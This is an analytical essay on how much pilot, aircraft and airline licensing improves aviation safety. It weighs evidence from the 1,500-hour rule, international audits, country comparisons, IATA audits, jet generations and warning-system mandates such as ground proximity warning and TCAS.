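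Test flying is another link between the missing permissions and the accidents. When a design needs a type certificate, the manufacturer's test pilots do the riskiest flying before any customer takes off. Among aircraft in accidents whose airframe hours are known, 18 percent of the amateur-built ones had flown less than 40 hours, compared with 1 percent of the factory-built ones. Without these early accidents in either group, the amateur-built accident rate would still be about 1.85 times the factory-built rate.

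Suppose that the official approvals explain all of the gap in equipment failures and nothing else. Without them, the fatal accident rate of factory-built aircraft would rise from 1.56 to about 2.64 per 100,000 hours, so the approvals would prevent about 40 percent of the fatal accidents these aircraft would otherwise have. This probably overstates the effect on equipment failures, because an established manufacturer without type certificates would still employ engineers and fear lawsuits, so its aircraft would fail less often than those built by hobbyists. But the estimate also leaves out any fatal accidents that the approvals prevent by making aircraft safer to handle.

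This is the best evidence in private flying that licensing saves lives, but certification has limits. The 2025 study found that the rate of fatal accidents from equipment failure across general aviation barely changed between 1990 and 2019, while the rate from other causes fell. The typical aircraft in the fleet is more than 45 years old. In aircraft with type certificates, the engine failed more often than any other equipment, usually from fatigue or corrosion in parts that the compulsory annual inspection does not reach.

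### The 1,500-hour rule

The most disputed recent change to airline licensing followed the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, and 50 people died. In 2010 Congress passed a law that required every Part 121 airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013. The certificate normally requires 1,500 flight hours. Before the change, generally only captains needed one, and a first officer could start with about 250 hours. The FAA set lower hour minimums for military pilots and graduates of aviation degree courses.

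The rule changed hiring less than the rise in the legal minimum suggests, because regional airlines already required more flight hours than the law did. The FAA's draft of the rule, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2012), put their average hiring minimum at about 750 hours. The agency therefore expected the requirement to delay a typical new pilot's airline career by about a year.

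The Colgan crash is weak evidence for the rule. The first officer had 2,244 hours at the time of the crash, though she had fewer than 1,500 when the airline hired her 13 months earlier. American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* reviews six fatal regional airline accidents and attributes three to pilot error. In all three, both pilots had more than 1,500 hours. The author works with a regional airline, and the rule raised such airlines' costs, but others can check the pilots' hours.

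He also quotes the FAA's accident investigation office, which found "little relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and airplane accidents". The FAA's final rule, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), estimates that the certificate requirement would cost $6.4 billion, before savings of $2.3 billion from the lower minimums for some pilots, and lists "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for it. The agency credited all of the expected benefits, worth $577 million, to two provisions that it had added itself: a new training course and a requirement that first officers qualify on the specific aircraft type they fly. These cost $313 million. The FAA forecast the benefits by judging which past accidents better training could have prevented, so the figure doesn't show that the training worked.

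Observations of airline crews also suggest that total hours matter little. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) reports on a study in which trained observers sat in on 287 flights at an Australian airline. First officers with 1,500 hours or fewer met the safety criteria for approaches as well as their more experienced colleagues did. They disconnected the autopilot later, at 655 feet on average, compared with 1,168 feet for their more experienced colleagues. When they flew with an experienced captain, the crew scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking, although the researchers thought this might be due to chance.

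The study covered only normal flights, but Colgan's crew failed in an emergency. Captains may also have given the harder flights to the more experienced pilot. The airline had chosen and trained all of these first officers, so the result applies to well-selected beginners, not to everyone with 250 hours.

The pilots' union, by contrast, concludes that the 1,500-hour rule has saved lives. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), written for the union, reports that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024.

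The timing undermines this claim. The union counts from 2010, but airlines had until August 2013 to comply. A 99.8 percent fall from 1,100 deaths leaves about two in 2010–2024, so almost no one died in the three and a half years when airlines could still hire first officers with 250 hours. The count also stops just before the PSA Airlines collision of January 2025, which killed all 64 people aboard the airliner. Including them would reduce the fall to about 94 percent. That would still be a large improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from everything else that was making flying safer, and the fatal accident rate had been falling since the 1990s. Congress had also acted after a cluster of crashes, as it did in 1938.

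No study has shown a safety benefit from the extra hours, and the agency that enforces them did not expect one. There could still be a small benefit, but fatal airline accidents are now so rare that it might take decades to appear in the accident data. The new training may have helped more, but it was introduced at nearly the same time as the extra hours, so the data can't separate their effects.

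### Commuter airlines

In the late 1970s commuter airlines, which operated under the lighter Part 135 rules, were about six times as risky as large airlines. The FAA tightened those rules in 1978. Commuter flying then became safer, which looks like a success for stricter licensing.

But over the same period, the commuter airlines were replacing piston-engined aircraft with turboprops. Turbine engines fail much less often, and the newer aircraft were generally better equipped. Airlines had commercial reasons to buy them, since deregulation in the same year opened up many short routes that large airlines no longer wanted. The rules may also have hastened the change by making old aircraft more expensive to keep in service, in which case licensing deserves some credit for the turboprops. It is impossible to tell how much, because there is no group of commuter airlines for which only the aircraft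 or only the rules changed.

The 1997 commuter rule is a slightly better test because nonscheduled operators stayed under Part 135. Their fatal accidents still fell by 45 percent, so any estimate of the rule's effect on commuter operators has to allow for a decline of that size without the rule.

The sharp fall in scheduled Part 135 accidents after 1997 also partly reflects a change in how accidents were counted. When the larger commuter airlines moved to Part 121, their accidents were counted there instead, so the Part 135 total would have dropped even if nobody had flown more safely. A proper test would compare the same airlines' safety records before and after the move. The Part 121 figures are only indirect evidence that the commuters became safer. The fatal accident rate under Part 121 kept falling after they joined, which would have been less likely if they had remained as dangerous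 as before. But many of them were replacing turboprops with regional jets by then, so better aircraft could again explain the improvement.

Both changes fit the view that stricter requirements made commuter flying safer. Neither gives a usable estimate of how much.

### Why licensed private flying is still dangerous

The largest difference in the American record, by far, is between general aviation and scheduled airline flights. The fatal accident rate in general aviation is 84 times higher, and the 2025 study of equipment failures cites 260 times. These figures come from different sources and may not be comparable, but either is far larger than any difference between groups of private pilots.

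General aviation is also licensed, and about 90 percent of its aircraft have type certificates. So a licence alone does not make private flying nearly as safe as airline flying.

The airlines' heavier licensing doesn't explain their whole safety advantage over general aviation either. Equipment failure causes only about 8 percent of general aviation accidents, so most would still happen with perfectly reliable aircraft. Research on the remainder has focused on pilots' poor decisions, weak skills, inadequate planning and lack of training. Airline flights have two professional pilots, who train regularly in simulators and fly turbine aircraft between well-equipped airports. A private pilot often flies alone for a few dozen hours a year (the median was 30 to 36 in the BasicMed study) in an aircraft with one piston engine.

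An operating certificate makes some of these differences compulsory, including an airline's training, maintenance system and management. This is an argument for requiring organisations to be licensed, since private pilots don't have to meet any similar requirements. But passengers and insurers would demand much of this anyway, and large airlines probably wouldn't fly long routes with one pilot and one piston engine even if the law allowed it. The gap reflects money, professional experience and the kind of flying as well as the rules, so an overall estimate can't use it to measure the effect of licensing.

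The smaller comparisons give a better idea of the size of licensing's effect. Private pilots under BasicMed had about the same accident rate as those with FAA medical certificates. Sport pilots had 1.8 times the accident risk of private pilots after adjusting for age, and amateur-built aircraft had 3.4 times the fatal accident rate of factory-built ones, without any adjustment for differences between their pilots. Even if licensing fully explained both differences and the two effects multiplied, the combined effect would be a factor of about six. Reaching a factor of 84 would require either much larger benefits from the airlines' operating certificates or, more plausibly, a large contribution from things that no licence requires.

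## Comparisons between countries and audited airlines

Almost every country licenses pilots, aircraft and airlines under standards set by ICAO, but some enforce those standards much better than others. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) reports that none of ICAO's then 191 member states complied fully. Comparing countries can therefore test the effect of enforcement, but not of licensing itself, because nearly all the airlines compared are licensed.

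### How outsiders grade regulators

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its checklist covers legislation, organisation, licensing, operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A country's score, called "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable audit questions it passes. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022-2024* gives an average score of 68.67 percent, and only 56.05 percent for accident investigation.

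ICAO also sorts the answers by the tasks a regulator has to perform. ICAO (2025) gives world averages for eight of these, including:

| Task | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Employing qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Countries are better at issuing licences than at checking on the holders afterwards or getting problems fixed.

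The FAA gives foreign regulators one of two ratings. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator licenses and oversees airlines in line with ICAO standards, and in Category 2 if it does not. Inspectors look at the country's aviation law, the regulator's funding and staff, and its record of resolving safety problems. A Category 2 rating has limited consequences. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica, the country's airlines could continue their existing services to the United States but could not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

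The EU can ban a single airline outright, or every airline that a country certifies. Pierobon (2016) traces the policy to several foreign airline crashes that killed Europeans in the early 2000s. Investigators found that inadequate oversight was a common factor. The EU published its first ban list in 2006. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that the EU typically banned airlines from countries that had failed to implement more than 75 percent of ICAO's standards. By June 2026 the list contained 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

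A ban can push a regulator to suspend airlines' licences. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines for 20 years. To help get the ban lifted, Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, which left seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

### Whether better regulators have safer airlines

ICAO itself reported in the early 2010s that audit scores correlate with accident rates. Spence tested this with controls, and a later version of the work appeared as Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are mostly zero and occasionally very large. In outline, such a model has the form:

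ln(expected deaths) = a + b × compliance + c × GDP + d × population

A negative b means that countries with better compliance have fewer deaths than others of similar wealth and size. Spence found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and that the result was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

This is some evidence that competent regulators make flying safer, but audit scores vary with more than wealth and size. Countries with high scores may also have newer aircraft, easier terrain and fewer flights by small turboprops. The score also covers more than licensing, including airports, air navigation and accident investigation. A country could score well and have few crashes because its air traffic control is good.

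Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe* (2025), studied airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and controlled for the airlines' financial health. Airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter legal regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. These three usually go together, because a government that enforces its laws well tends to build good airports too. The study also found more accidents at airlines whose directors were less qualified, sat on more boards or changed more often.

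Published tests of whether FAA ratings or EU bans predict accident rates are hard to find. In the review that Werfelman describes, the European Commission called its own ban list "a success story from every angle" because airlines had corrected their faults and regulators had withdrawn certificates. This evidence doesn't show that there were fewer crashes. Banned airlines continued to fly outside Europe, so researchers could in principle follow their accident rates there. But Oster and colleagues point out that flight data are missing for many of the airlines that have fatal accidents, so nobody can calculate reliable rates for them.

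### Rich and poor countries

Arnold Barnett's comparisons avoid some of these data problems by pooling countries into large groups. The richest group consists of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. The "advancing" group includes newly rich places such as Singapore and South Korea and industrialising ones such as Brazil, China and India. All other countries are in the third group. INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010) gives his results for 2000–2007, and Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, gives those for the next decade:

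| Death risk per flight | Richest | Advancing | Less developed | Less developed v richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 | 18 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 21.6 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 27 times |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but within the richest group, the differences between countries were smaller than chance alone would usually produce. *How Safe Is It To Fly?* (Barnett, 2015) reports that American airlines had a lower death risk than those of other rich countries in the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 2008–2015, and a higher one in the 1990s and 2000–2007. If some rich countries' regulators are better than others, the effect is too small to see in the death figures.

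The advancing group helps separate wealth from other causes. In 2000–2007 it had seven times the death risk of the richest group, although some of its members were about as rich. Barnett wondered whether a culture of deference to authority, which might stop a co-pilot from challenging the captain, could explain the difference. But the group's risk then fell by a factor of 3.3 in 2008–2012, and in *Moving Up* (Barnett 2013) he doubted that a gap remained to explain. Culture rarely changes that quickly, though regulators, fleets and training can. Barnett's figures can't separate the effects of those three.

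China and Eastern Europe improved most. In 2008–2017 China's death risk was 1 in 79.6 million boardings, and Eastern European airlines had no passenger deaths. Several Eastern European countries had recently joined the EU and adopted its aviation rules, but their airlines were also replacing Soviet-designed aircraft. Newer generations of aircraft are safer partly for reasons other than regulation, so stricter oversight may not explain all of the improvement.

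Whether the poorest countries improved depends on the measure. Their risk per flight did not improve in the table above, but MIT News reports that their risk per boarding fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–2017. MIT News also reports that in 2018–2022 the top two groups each had a death risk of about 1 in 80 million boardings, and the third group's risk was 36.5 times the first group's.

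Part of that last gap comes from the grouping, because Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries by their safety records. When Barnett had earlier moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group for 2008–2017, the per-boarding gap between the top and bottom groups grew from 22-fold to 28-fold using the same accident data.

### Airlines flying the same routes

Airlines from poor countries mostly fly in poor countries, so their safety records reflect both the quality of the airline and the danger of the place. Routes between rich and poor countries allow a better test, because airlines from both fly them. If home regulators caused most of the difference in safety, rich countries' airlines would be much safer on these routes too.

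Barnett and Alexander Wang made this comparison in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000):

| International jet flights, 1987–1996 | Death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Within the rich world | 1 in 5 million |
| Between rich and developing countries, rich countries' airlines | 1 in 600,000 |
| Between rich and developing countries, developing countries' airlines | 1 in 600,000 |
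| Within the developing world | 1 in 400,000 |

The two groups of airlines had equally good safety records on the routes they shared. On those routes, passengers on rich countries' airlines faced about eight times the risk of passengers on international flights within the rich world. These airlines had the same licences and regulators on both kinds of route. Barnett and Wang concluded that the flying environment may matter more than which airline is flying.

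A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each end of a route contributes half the risk and the airline's nationality adds nothing. The death risk is 0.2 per million flights within the rich world and 2.5 within the developing world. A route between the two should then have a risk of 1.35 per million, or 1 in 740,000, which is close to the actual 1 in 600,000.

Later data are consistent with this. Barnett (2006) found a risk of 1 in 1.5 million for both groups on shared routes in 2000–2005. For the longer period 2000–2015, he estimated 1 in 2 million for rich countries' airlines and 1 in 2.5 million for the others.

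The main weakness is the small number of crashes. In 1987–1996, rich countries' airlines had the equivalent of about four crashes with no survivors on these routes, and developing countries' airlines had about five. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio between their risks runs from 0.3 to 4. The data are therefore consistent with the home regulator making a fourfold difference, but hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference, which was the gap between the two groups across all their international flights.

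Selection could also hide an effect of licensing. The airlines that fly from Lagos to London are probably among the best in their country, and they have to satisfy foreign authorities as well as their own. The FAA began rating foreign regulators in 1992, and the EU's bans followed in 2006. Such checks might have kept out airlines that weak regulators had failed to stop, so the equal records on shared routes could be partly due to licensing by the destination country. This could explain why developing countries' airlines did as well as their rivals on those routes, but not why rich countries' airlines did so much worse on them than on routes between rich countries.

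Airports, air traffic control, weather services and terrain therefore probably account for much of the gap between countries. Governments are responsible for most of these, so competent government still matters, but mainly through functions other than licensing airlines. This conclusion is less certain for small domestic airlines that never fly to a rich country. Weak enforcement may do the most harm at these airlines, and the shared routes provide no evidence about them.

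### Private audits

IATA runs its own certification scheme, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), in which auditors check whether an airline meets standards derived from ICAO's. AirlineRatings' *Which airlines have the lowest accident rates?* reports that IATA has required its members to pass since 2006 and that the three global airline alliances also require it. IATA's figures cover only licensed airlines, so they compare airlines that have both a licence and a private audit with airlines that have only a licence.

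Audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 and other airlines had 2.55, according to IATA. The averages for 2019–2023 were similar, at 0.84 and 2.24 (Tribune Online, 2024). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 2025 rates imply about 30 accidents at audited airlines and 21 at others, which gives a rough 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 4.5 for the ratio of the other airlines' rate to the audited airlines' rate. If the audits caused the whole gap, they would prevent 62 percent of the accidents that audited airlines would otherwise have.

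But airlines that seek an audit differ from those that don't. A large airline that wants to join an alliance has a strong reason to apply, and it probably already has modern jets, experienced managers and good airports. A small airline flying turboprops between remote towns has less to gain. In 2025 turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets 1.03, so a difference in fleets alone would produce part of the gap between audited and unaudited airlines.

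IATA's *Safety* (2024) separates the two kinds of aircraft for IATA members and other airlines. Members are nearly the same group as audited airlines, because all members that are eligible for the audit have passed it. The table gives fatality risk per million flights, averaged over 2019–2023:

| | IATA members | Other airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Turboprops | 0.06 | 1.10 | 18 |
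| All aircraft | 0.04 | 0.28 | 7 |

Most of the difference disappears among jets, although these figures depend on only a few crashes. The turboprop gap could reflect bad airlines or where they fly. African airlines have averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights over the past five years, compared with 1.27 worldwide, and turboprops were involved in 71 percent of their accidents in 2025.

Accidents in 2025 give another reason to doubt that the audit explains most of the better safety record of audited airlines. IATA's published rates imply that its members had about 21 of the 30 accidents at audited airlines that year. The other nine or so happened to audited airlines outside IATA, which made only about 1.5 million flights. Their rate was therefore about six accidents per million flights, worse than the rate for unaudited airlines. This may be a fluke, since the figures in IATA (2025) imply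 that this group had only one accident in 2023 and two in 2024. Still, if passing the audit were what made IATA members safe, other airlines that passed it should have had similar records.

A better design would follow the same airlines over time. When IATA made the audit compulsory in 2006, existing members had to pass it whether or not they would have volunteered. Researchers could compare the change in those members' accident rates with the change at airlines of similar size, fleet and region that had no audit:

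effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of whatever was making all airlines safer. Permanent differences between the two groups cancel out as well. The estimate would still be wrong if the members were already improving faster than the others, so researchers would need several years of data from before 2006 to check for that.

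Such a study would also need about 1,000 accidents, 250 in each of the four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction. The whole industry averaged 48 a year from 2016 to 2025 (IATA, 2026), so the study would have to cover about twenty years of worldwide flying. Minor incidents would provide more data, but they are as poor a guide to the risk of dying as total accidents are. Barnett and Wang found correlations between −0.10 and −0.34 for major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996.

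## What engineering and accident-cause studies credit

A single rule or audit rarely prevents enough crashes for its effect to show in accident totals. Engineers partly address this by sorting accidents by type and checking which types become less common when a new technology arrives. If terrain warning systems work, crashes into mountains should decline much faster than runway accidents, and mainly among aircraft that carry the systems. Better airlines or airports would instead reduce several types of accident at once.

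### How researchers assign causes

Most accidents have several causes, so the sorting involves choices. Oster and colleagues give the example of an engine that fails on take-off and a crew that then mishandles the emergency. Either a better engine or a better response would have prevented the crash. Researchers who record the last chance to avoid an accident would blame the pilots, and those who record the first thing to go wrong would blame the engine. Oster and colleagues chose the first failure, partly because the other approach blames pilots so often that it reveals little. These are their results for US accidents that killed passengers between 1990 and 2011:

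| First cause | Large airlines (Part 121) | Commuter and charter (Part 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 31% | 23% |
| Pilot error | 27% | 70% |
| Weather | 8% | 4% |
| Air traffic control | 4% | 1% |
| Terrorism, conflict or crime | 15% | 1% |

The airline column covers only 26 accidents, so 31 percent is eight accidents. Shares are also a poor measure of progress. If a warning device eliminates one kind of pilot error, the share of accidents due to equipment failure rises even if equipment fails no more often, whereas the rate of equipment-failure accidents stays the same.

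Cause studies probably underestimate how much licensing improved safety. They are best at measuring the effect of a device designed to prevent one type of accident. Pilot examinations, inspections and certification tests should each reduce many types a little, which leaves no recognisable pattern in the accident data. And if certification keeps a bad design out of service, the crashes that design would have had never appear in any database.

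### Engines, simulators and crew training

The same difficulty affects some of the most important technical advances. Jet engines have far fewer moving parts than large piston engines and fail less often. They also let aircraft cruise above much of the weather. Simulators let crews practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and challenge each other's mistakes, dates from the 1970s and became standard practice in the 1980s, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*.

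Oster and colleagues give no before-and-after rates for any of these advances. Their table is consistent with a large benefit from airline training, since pilot error starts a much smaller share of accidents at large airlines than at small operators. But Oster and colleagues say the reasons for this difference are not well understood, and small operators also fly in harder conditions.

Licensing contributed more to some of these advances than to others. Airlines had strong commercial reasons to buy jets, which were faster and carried more people. But an operating certificate makes recurrent training compulsory, and an airline short of money might otherwise cut it.

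### Airbus's four generations of jets

Airbus sorts commercial jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and calculates a fatal accident rate for each:

| Generation | First year | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
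| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers interpret the pilot's control inputs. With flight-envelope protection, they also resist or block commands that would make the aircraft fly too slowly, bank too steeply, or otherwise go outside safe limits.

Each rate is a ten-year average. The third- and fourth-generation rates both cover the decade to 2025, so they are for aircraft that flew in the same years. The first-generation rate covers roughly 1972–1981, and the second-generation rate roughly 1999–2008. The eightfold gap between the second and third generations therefore includes the effect of other improvements made between those periods.

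Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* links particular technologies to particular types of accident. Fatal crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground or water ("terrain crashes" below) were 87 percent rarer in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. Fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91 percent rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, and the fourth generation has had none in the past decade. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, were 60 percent rarer in the fourth generation than in the third.

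Airbus has an interest in these results, because its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus leaves out the crash of a Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Adding that crash would raise the fourth generation's rate to roughly 0.05. The third generation includes the Boeing 737 MAX, a recent design whose two fatal crashes are discussed in a later section.

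Selection is the more serious problem, because new aircraft tend to go to richer and better-run airlines, which fly to better airports. But if that explained the whole difference, all types of accident should have fallen by about the same proportion. If better airlines, better airports and later dates explained the entire 60 percent fall in runway excursions, and reduced loss-of-control accidents equally, loss-of-control accidents would have fallen to 40 percent of the third generation's rate. They fell to 9 percent, so something specific to loss of control, probably flight-envelope protection, removed more than three quarters of the remaining accidents.

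This calculation assumes that a good airline reduces both types of accident equally, which may be wrong. But IATA's figures also suggest that selection doesn't fully explain the difference between jet generations. Among jets, IATA members had about two thirds of the fatality risk of other airlines, while fourth-generation jets have less than a third of the fatal accident rate of third-generation jets.

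Manufacturers developed flight-envelope protection and airlines chose to buy it. Regulators had to approve the technology, but they did not require airlines to adopt it. Boeing still sells the 737 MAX, which Airbus places in the third generation of jets, the one before flight-envelope protection was introduced.

### Ground proximity warning

In the 1960s and 1970s, there was about one fatal terrain crash a month worldwide, according to *GPWS and Don Bateman* (Levin, 2016). Most happened at night or in cloud, when the crew did not know where they were.

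Don Bateman, an engineer at a small electronics company that later became part of Honeywell, developed a warning device in the late 1960s. He worked with Scandinavian Airlines, which had lost an aircraft this way in 1960. The device used radio waves to measure an aircraft's height above the ground and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was descending too fast or the ground was rising towards it.

Some airlines adopted the terrain warning device before they had to. Scandinavian Airlines and Pan Am were among the first to order it, according to AviationPros' *Honeywell's Don Bateman Named 2013 Recipient of Elmer A. Sperry Award*. *System monitors terrain closure* (1974) reported that Scandinavian's new DC-10s would carry the device and that Douglas, the planes' manufacturer, would offer it as standard equipment. But most airlines had not fitted it, according to *Breaking the Chain*, from the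 Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

The FAA's final rule, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, shows that the agency proposed requiring the device on 12 September 1974, eleven weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington on 1 December, killing all 92 people aboard. Several commenters objected that existing instruments gave pilots enough warning. The FAA adopted the rule on 18 December and gave airlines until 1 December 1975 to comply, a shorter period than it had first proposed. AOPA writes that the TWA crash finally spurred the FAA to require the device. The crash may have hurried the agency, but earlier crashes had already persuaded it to act.

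The first version gave many false alarms, so crews often ignored it or lost time deciding whether to believe it. It also detected only the ground below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead.

Bateman's enhanced version compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the world's terrain, and his team bought Soviet military maps to build it. Working prototypes existed by the early 1990s. United Airlines helped test the system for FAA certification, but most airlines objected to the cost. Levin quotes an American Airlines executive as saying, "We don't want another box."

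On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The plane carried the older device, which sounded 13 seconds before impact. Within days American wanted the new one, and it agreed to install it voluntarily. United then did the same, and other airlines followed. The FAA proposed a mandate in 1998 and issued it in March 2000. New aircraft had to comply from March 2002 and existing ones by March 2005. Honeywell already had orders for almost 11,000 systems by the spring of 2000, according to FlightGlobal. Some buyers were probably anticipating the rule, but American's decision came more than two years before the FAA proposed it.

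AOPA gives accident rates for large Western-built jets before the first mandate and around the time the enhanced system arrived:

| Terrain crashes per million flights | 1965–1974 | 1995–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Western Europe | 1.20 | 0.01 | −99% |
| Rest of the world | 1.00 | 0.63 | −38% |

The two parts of the world started with similar rates, and the rate fell much further where airlines and regulators had adopted the devices most widely. The 1995–2002 rate for North America and Western Europe is probably based on a single crash, but the fall would still exceed 90 percent with several more. The devices can't account for all of the fall, because richer countries also improved their training and air traffic control. The mandate for the enhanced system contributed almost nothing, since airlines had until 2005 to finish installing it, so any contribution from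 regulation came mainly from the 1974 rule.

The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, had earlier found signs that terrain crashes had become less common in the United States but not worldwide. It suggested that this might be because some countries didn't require the device.

Evidence on individual aircraft supports the same conclusion. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes a Dutch study of 156 terrain crashes between 1988 and 1994, in which 75 percent of the aircraft had no ground proximity warning. If half of all flights lacked the device, aircraft without it had three times the risk of such a crash, and if a tenth did, they had 27 times the risk. Aircraft without the device may also have flown for worse airlines, so its absence may not explain all of the added risk.

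The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) cites two government studies, which estimated that the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the crashes they examined. These estimates assume that crews respond to the warnings. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reports that no US-registered aircraft with the system had crashed into terrain by May 2006. But Bateman (2015), in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?*, lists four later crashes of aircraft that carried it, including a cargo jet in Alabama in 2013. He judged that the crews could have avoided three of the four by responding as trained. In one, near Islamabad, the warnings lasted more than a minute.

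### Collision avoidance

Government did much more to create the collision avoidance system. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, the airlines began the first concerted effort to develop one, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a report by a research agency of Congress. An engineer at the manufacturer Bendix contributed the central idea, which was to base warnings on time rather than distance:

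time to closest approach ≈ distance between the aircraft / closing speed

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will collide in 20 seconds. The modern collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend when the time to collision falls below about 25 seconds. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the pilots don't both climb or both descend.

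Several manufacturers had built working collision-avoidance systems by the early 1970s. But these gave too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace, and they detected only aircraft with the same equipment. The FAA began developing the technology itself in 1971. A design from the mid-1970s could detect aircraft without the same equipment by using the radio transponders that airliners already carried for air traffic control. A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the FAA to increase its efforts, and in 1981 it chose an improved version of this design, known as TCAS. Piedmont Airlines tested prototypes on passenger flights in 1982 and 1987.

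A 1986 collision between an airliner and a private aircraft over Cerritos, California, led to the mandate. In December 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require the collision-avoidance system on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline it later moved to the end of 1993. The first production units entered regular service in June 1990, after the law passed, so there is no record of how many airlines would have bought the system without it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the "forcing effect of legislation" was probably necessary to get the full benefit early.

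The FAA estimates that the collision-avoidance system reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it, even counting the few it causes. The estimate comes from safety studies, not from comparing crash counts before and after the system was introduced. Collisions were already rare. The Office of Technology Assessment counted two involving large airliners in US airspace in the 15 years before 1989. A 90 percent reduction in that rate would prevent about one collision every eight years, though growing traffic would have increased the danger. The system also depends on pilots following its instructions. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the one the system had instructed.

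### How much mandates add

The contribution of a mandate is smaller than that of the device it covers, because some airlines would have bought the device anyway. A simple formula separates the two:

fall in fatal accidents due to the mandate = s × e × (c₁ − c₀)

Here s is the share of fatal accidents of the relevant type, e is the fraction of those that the device prevents, c₁ is the share of flights that carry the device under the mandate, and c₀ is the share that would carry it without one. Suppose that terrain crashes make up a third of fatal accidents, the device prevents 90 percent of them, and the mandate puts it on every flight. The mandate then prevents 6 percent of all fatal accidents if 80 percent of flights would have carried the device anyway, and 24 percent if only 20 percent would have.

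Nobody can observe c₀ once a mandate is in force, but optional equipment gives some idea of it. Bateman's team added functions to the same box, including one that alerts pilots when they are approaching or lining up with a runway. Regulators did not require this function, and most airlines don't have it, according to AviationPros' *Don Bateman Saved More Lives Than Anyone in Aviation History*. Airlines and manufacturers want to avoid the extra pilot training. Airbus's runway overrun protection, which airlines have mostly fitted by choice, had reached 18 percent of the world fleet in 2025, although technologies of this kind have been available for more than 18 years.

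Such comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of mandates, because regulators tend to choose the most valuable devices, which airlines have the most reason to buy anyway. After the Cali crash, large U.S. airlines adopted the enhanced terrain warning before a rule required it. So c₀ was probably high for them, and the mandate mainly got slower airlines to adopt it too.

Mandates seem to have mattered more for smaller operators. The FAA did not require ground proximity warning systems on small commuter turboprops until 1992, because experts had thought that these aircraft could climb away from danger more easily. Later studies found that the systems could have prevented many of their crashes. When the FAA required an enhanced version on business aircraft, the industry's trade association, NBAA (2000), objected that the rule ignored business aviation's excellent safety record. But one of the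 government studies behind the rule had examined 44 terrain crashes in private and business flying and concluded that the enhanced system would have prevented 95 percent of them. NBAA (2026) now recommends the technology, credits it with a 98 percent fall in airline terrain crashes over two decades, and warns that business aviation is still at risk.

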